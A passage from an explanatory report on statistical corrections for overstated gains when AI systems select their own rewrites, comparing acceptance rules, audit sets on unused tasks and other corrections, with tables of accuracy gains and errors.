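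The best rule in these tests used a pilot experiment to estimate how often rewrites help and by how much. With 16 items, it beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, but the pilot needs a large evaluation set.

These advantages disappeared over whole runs. In the main study, systems with 16 selection items ended with these gains in held-out accuracy:

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar's test | Select-then-confirm | Pilot-based rule |
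|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

Averaged over all four, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, a difference that could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs. This was harmless on Banking77, where few rewrites helped, but it missed most of the available gain on TREC.

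The whole runs reused the same items, unlike the single decisions, so lock-in may already have made later rewrites harder to accept, leaving little benefit from an extra test. Rejecting a good early rewrite also loses more than the gain from that one decision, because later rewrites can't build on it.

This is weaker evidence against PACE than against the other rules. Hu and Tang tested the published version only on single decisions. For whole runs they used a variant that adjusts the size of its bets, and they ran each setting only three times. With 64 items on TREC, the smaller model gained 16.0 points with the variant and 17.8 with greedy acceptance. But the variant's selection-set score was only 0.3 points above its held-out accuracy, compared with 7.4 points for greedy acceptance. With 16 items, the variant accepted nothing, so it produced no gain.

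A strict rule may therefore still be worthwhile if a bad change would do serious harm, for instance when each accepted version goes straight to users. If a developer can measure a research system again before release, greedy acceptance on a larger selection set looks better.

### Measuring again on unused tasks

The simplest correction is to score the first and last versions on tasks that the system has never used for selection. Hu and Tang tried this with 64 such tasks, which they call an audit set. Scoring both versions took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number a system with 16 selection tasks uses in a whole run. The average overstatement fell from 10.8 points to zero, and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7.

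An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. More audit items help at the usual slow rate:

| Audit items | Extra evaluations | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 64 | 7.7 |
| 64 | 128 | 5.7 |
| 128 | 256 | 4.4 |

Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points reliably would take a few hundred items.

A small audit can be less accurate than the score it replaces. When systems selected on 256 items, their reported gains were 1.8 points too high on average, with a typical error of 4.7 points. A 64-item audit removed the bias, but its typical error was 6.7 points.

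Averaging many runs makes the audit more useful. If the errors in 25 runs are independent, averaging reduces the audit's typical error from 6.7 points to 6.7/5, or 1.3 points. The average of the 25 reported gains would have a typical error of about 2.0 points, because averaging does not remove their 1.8-point bias.

An audit set also loses its value if developers use it to make choices. If they audit five versions and release the one with the best result, that result is again biased upward by the winner's curse.

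### The corrections compared

None of these methods corrects a baseline that is too low. A frozen control is still the best way to find out how many false gains a method produces.

| Correction | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves | How it did when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on the same questions | Noise between runs | About nine runs per system for a 2-point gain | Choice of tasks, differences between computers and training runs | Comparing systems question by question as well cut the gap needed on HumanEval from 12 points to between 2 and 4 |
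| Clustered standard errors | False precision from related questions | Almost nothing | The uncertainty itself; unreliable with few groups | Standard errors sometimes more than tripled |
| Small-sample intervals | Intervals that are too narrow or impossible | Almost nothing | The uncertainty itself | 29 out of 30 gives 83% to 99%, instead of 90% to 103% |
| Shrinkage | Average overstatement of selected gains | No new runs, but needs a relevant group | Errors shared by the whole group | Overstatement fell from 10.8 points to 0.7, typical error only from 15.5 to 10.7 |
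| m-out-of-N bootstrap | Average luck of a leaderboard winner | No new runs, but needs results for every task | The luck of a particular winner, hidden variants | Removed 85% of the overstatement in simulations |
| SIREN | Overstated results of tuning | A separate set of questions | Variation between searches; may not describe the released version | Could change whether tuning seemed to help |
| Stricter acceptance rules | Harmful changes accepted by luck | Missed improvements | Errors from reusing questions | Helped single decisions on small sets, but did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs |
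| Audit on unused tasks | Average overstatement from selection | 128 evaluations for 64 items | Noise from the small audit set | Overstatement fell from 10.8 points to zero, typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 |
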